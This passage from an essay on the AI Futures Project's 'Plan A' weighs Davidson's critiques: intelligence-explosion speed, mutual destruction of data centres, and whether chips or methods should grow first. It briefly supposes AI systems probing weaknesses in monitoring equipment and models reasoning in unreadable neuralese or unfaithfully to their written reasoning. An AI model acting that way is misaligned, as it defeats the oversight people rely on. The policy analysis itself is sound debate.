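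Both calculations probably exaggerate the speed, because they assume that more compute speeds up every part of the research. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that if one step takes a week to show whether it worked, extra chips won't shorten the week. Suppose the original year included ten such steps, one after another. They would take 70 days, so the explosion would last about 82 days if everything else became 25 times as fast, and still more than 70 days if everything else became 625 times as fast. Most of the growth in chips after 2033 would therefore make little difference. Nobody knows how many unavoidable waits there would be, and AI might find ways around some of them.

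The overhang includes methods as well as chips. Companies under Plan A must publish their new methods, and the governments decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden methods at once. During the 2030s, more countries and companies would also acquire enough chips for a fast explosion, and each would have reason to fear that another might go first.

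How much danger the extra compute adds depends on what would happen without the plan. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it faster can't add much danger. But a shortage of compute might have prevented the explosion altogether, in which case the plan would remove that obstacle. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats such a shortage as one of the strongest objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

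Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan A leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe if it holds and an 80% chance if it collapses. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% without the plan should favour the plan unless it is more than 60% likely to collapse. For someone who thinks the chance is 10% without the plan, that threshold falls to about 7%.

### The threat to destroy the chips

The AI Futures Project knew about this problem, and its plan includes a remedy called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the other country. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy that country's data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change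 the ending*, a summary of the interview with Kokotajlo, explains that putting the data centres in third countries should make it possible to destroy them without bloodshed or a world war.

This differs from Hendrycks and his co-authors' idea of deterrence by sabotage because both countries would agree in advance to make their data centres easy to destroy. It would still work only if each country could detect a violation in time. If detection took a day, a 14-hour explosion would be over, and one lasting 3.7 days would be about a quarter complete. The violator could also copy its new models and methods to a safe place before losing its chips. It might have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment, so Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse such work.

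The other country would then have to act quickly. A violator could secretly disable the shut-off mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the region around its own sites, but a third AI power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up and only China could reach some of its data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

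Davidson worries most that a country would be able to destroy its rival's chips but choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. The same fear would discourage a country from punishing a violation, since the violator could destroy its data centres in return. The punishing country would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robots, because these could quickly replace the lost chips. By 2040, such an exchange would destroy most of both countries' physical economies.

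If the United States broke the deal, China would have a further reason to hesitate before setting off the mutual destruction of compute. Under the plan, China would have 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States 35%. Both would also keep some chips in storage, out of each other's reach, in the same proportions as before the deal, when China had 8% and the United States 80%. If the rest were destroyed, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. A Chinese leader who doubted that misaligned AI was a serious threat would probably prefer to race instead.

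Davidson suggests a possible solution, which is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but an error could destroy much of the world economy. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each year, the chance of at least one over a decade would be about 10%. The idea also conflicts with Trump and Xi's agreement in November to keep humans involved in any major military action.

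Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign countries with their own interests. Either could demand payment or protection, or change its mind after an election. Friedman adds that making data centres vulnerable doesn't necessarily make the situation stable.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Davidson's criticism constructive. In the discussion under Plan A's announcement, the AI Futures Project defended letting the chip supply grow faster than methods improve, but only under a reversible deal in which each side can destroy the other's chips. Davidson's main doubt is whether either country would carry out that threat, and the defence does not resolve this doubt.

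### Should chips or methods grow first?

Davidson instead proposes banning new chips and chip factories, and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. If the agreement collapsed, far fewer chips would be available to speed up an intelligence explosion.

The main argument for letting the number of chips grow instead is that the resulting AI may be easier to supervise. Today's most capable models write out many of their reasoning steps in words that people or other AI systems can read. A more efficient model might reason in what AI researchers call neuralese, long lists of numbers that no human understands. A developer with plenty of chips can make AI more capable by running a very large model that reasons in words, while a developer with few chips has more reason to use a smaller model that reasons in neuralese.

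Davidson accepts that this is a major advantage, though written reasoning helps only if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Some of the advantage may come from the agreement rather than the chips. Astral Codex Ten argues that developers under Plan A would have no reason to rush towards unreadable reasoning, because they would no longer be racing. A deal that limited chips could also forbid neuralese, if both countries accepted slower progress. Davidson thinks people will eventually have to learn how to align systems that use neuralese anyway, and could do so with help from weaker models whose reasoning they can read.

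Better methods are also harder to keep away from secret projects. In the earlier example, a country hid 1.5% of its chips, which gave a secret project 75,000. If methods became three times as efficient every year and the project learned all of them, after three years those chips could do the work of about two million today (75,000 × 27). That is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the known data centres grew 100-fold and methods stayed the same, the secret project would fall 100 times further behind. Davidson suggests better security and methods that work only on a very large scale or on special chips. These would reduce the leakage but probably not stop it.

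A limit on chips might also slow the development of better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models progress in the length of tasks that AI can complete. In the model, investment in compute also produces better methods, so slower growth in compute slows AI progress both directly and by slowing improvements in methods. This supports a limit on chips, but the model assumes that software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion. If it can, existing chips would be enough to start one even if new chips were banned.

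In the discussion of Plan A, one participant proposed going further by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them, and the specialised machines inside those factories. He estimated that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to renew a failed agreement. He also trusted governments much more to control physical objects than to control ideas. A proponent of the plan replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more in a world without other advanced AI, particularly if it made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient. The participant answered that chips probably fail after about five years of use, so the project would soon need replacements that nobody was making.

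Davidson leans towards starting with better methods because that choice seems easier to reverse. Governments that limit chips at first can build more later, but they would find it very hard to destroy a huge and valuable stock of chips once they had allowed it. Methods are difficult to reverse in another way, since people can't forget an idea once it has spread, whereas a government could at least bomb a data centre. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest if developers can keep their new methods secret, which would mean giving up the public research that Plan A requires.

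He also worries that Plan A would bring China almost level with the United States in chips and methods. If the deal then collapsed, China would have a much better chance of winning the race, and he thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. But a more even balance could make the deal less likely to collapse. In Roussel and colleagues' model, equal rivals could sometimes maintain a joint pause that would fail if one had a moderate lead.

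Neither approach removes the chips that developers buy before any agreement. Plan A's threat of destruction applies to compute built after the deal, and countries would keep their earlier stock. If the world's compute tripled every year, signing the deal two years later would make that stock nine times as large. If the deal then collapsed and the two countries destroyed all the newer chips, an intelligence explosion on the remaining ones would be three times as fast as it would have been with the earlier signing under the square-root assumption, and almost five times as fast under the AI Futures Project's assumption.
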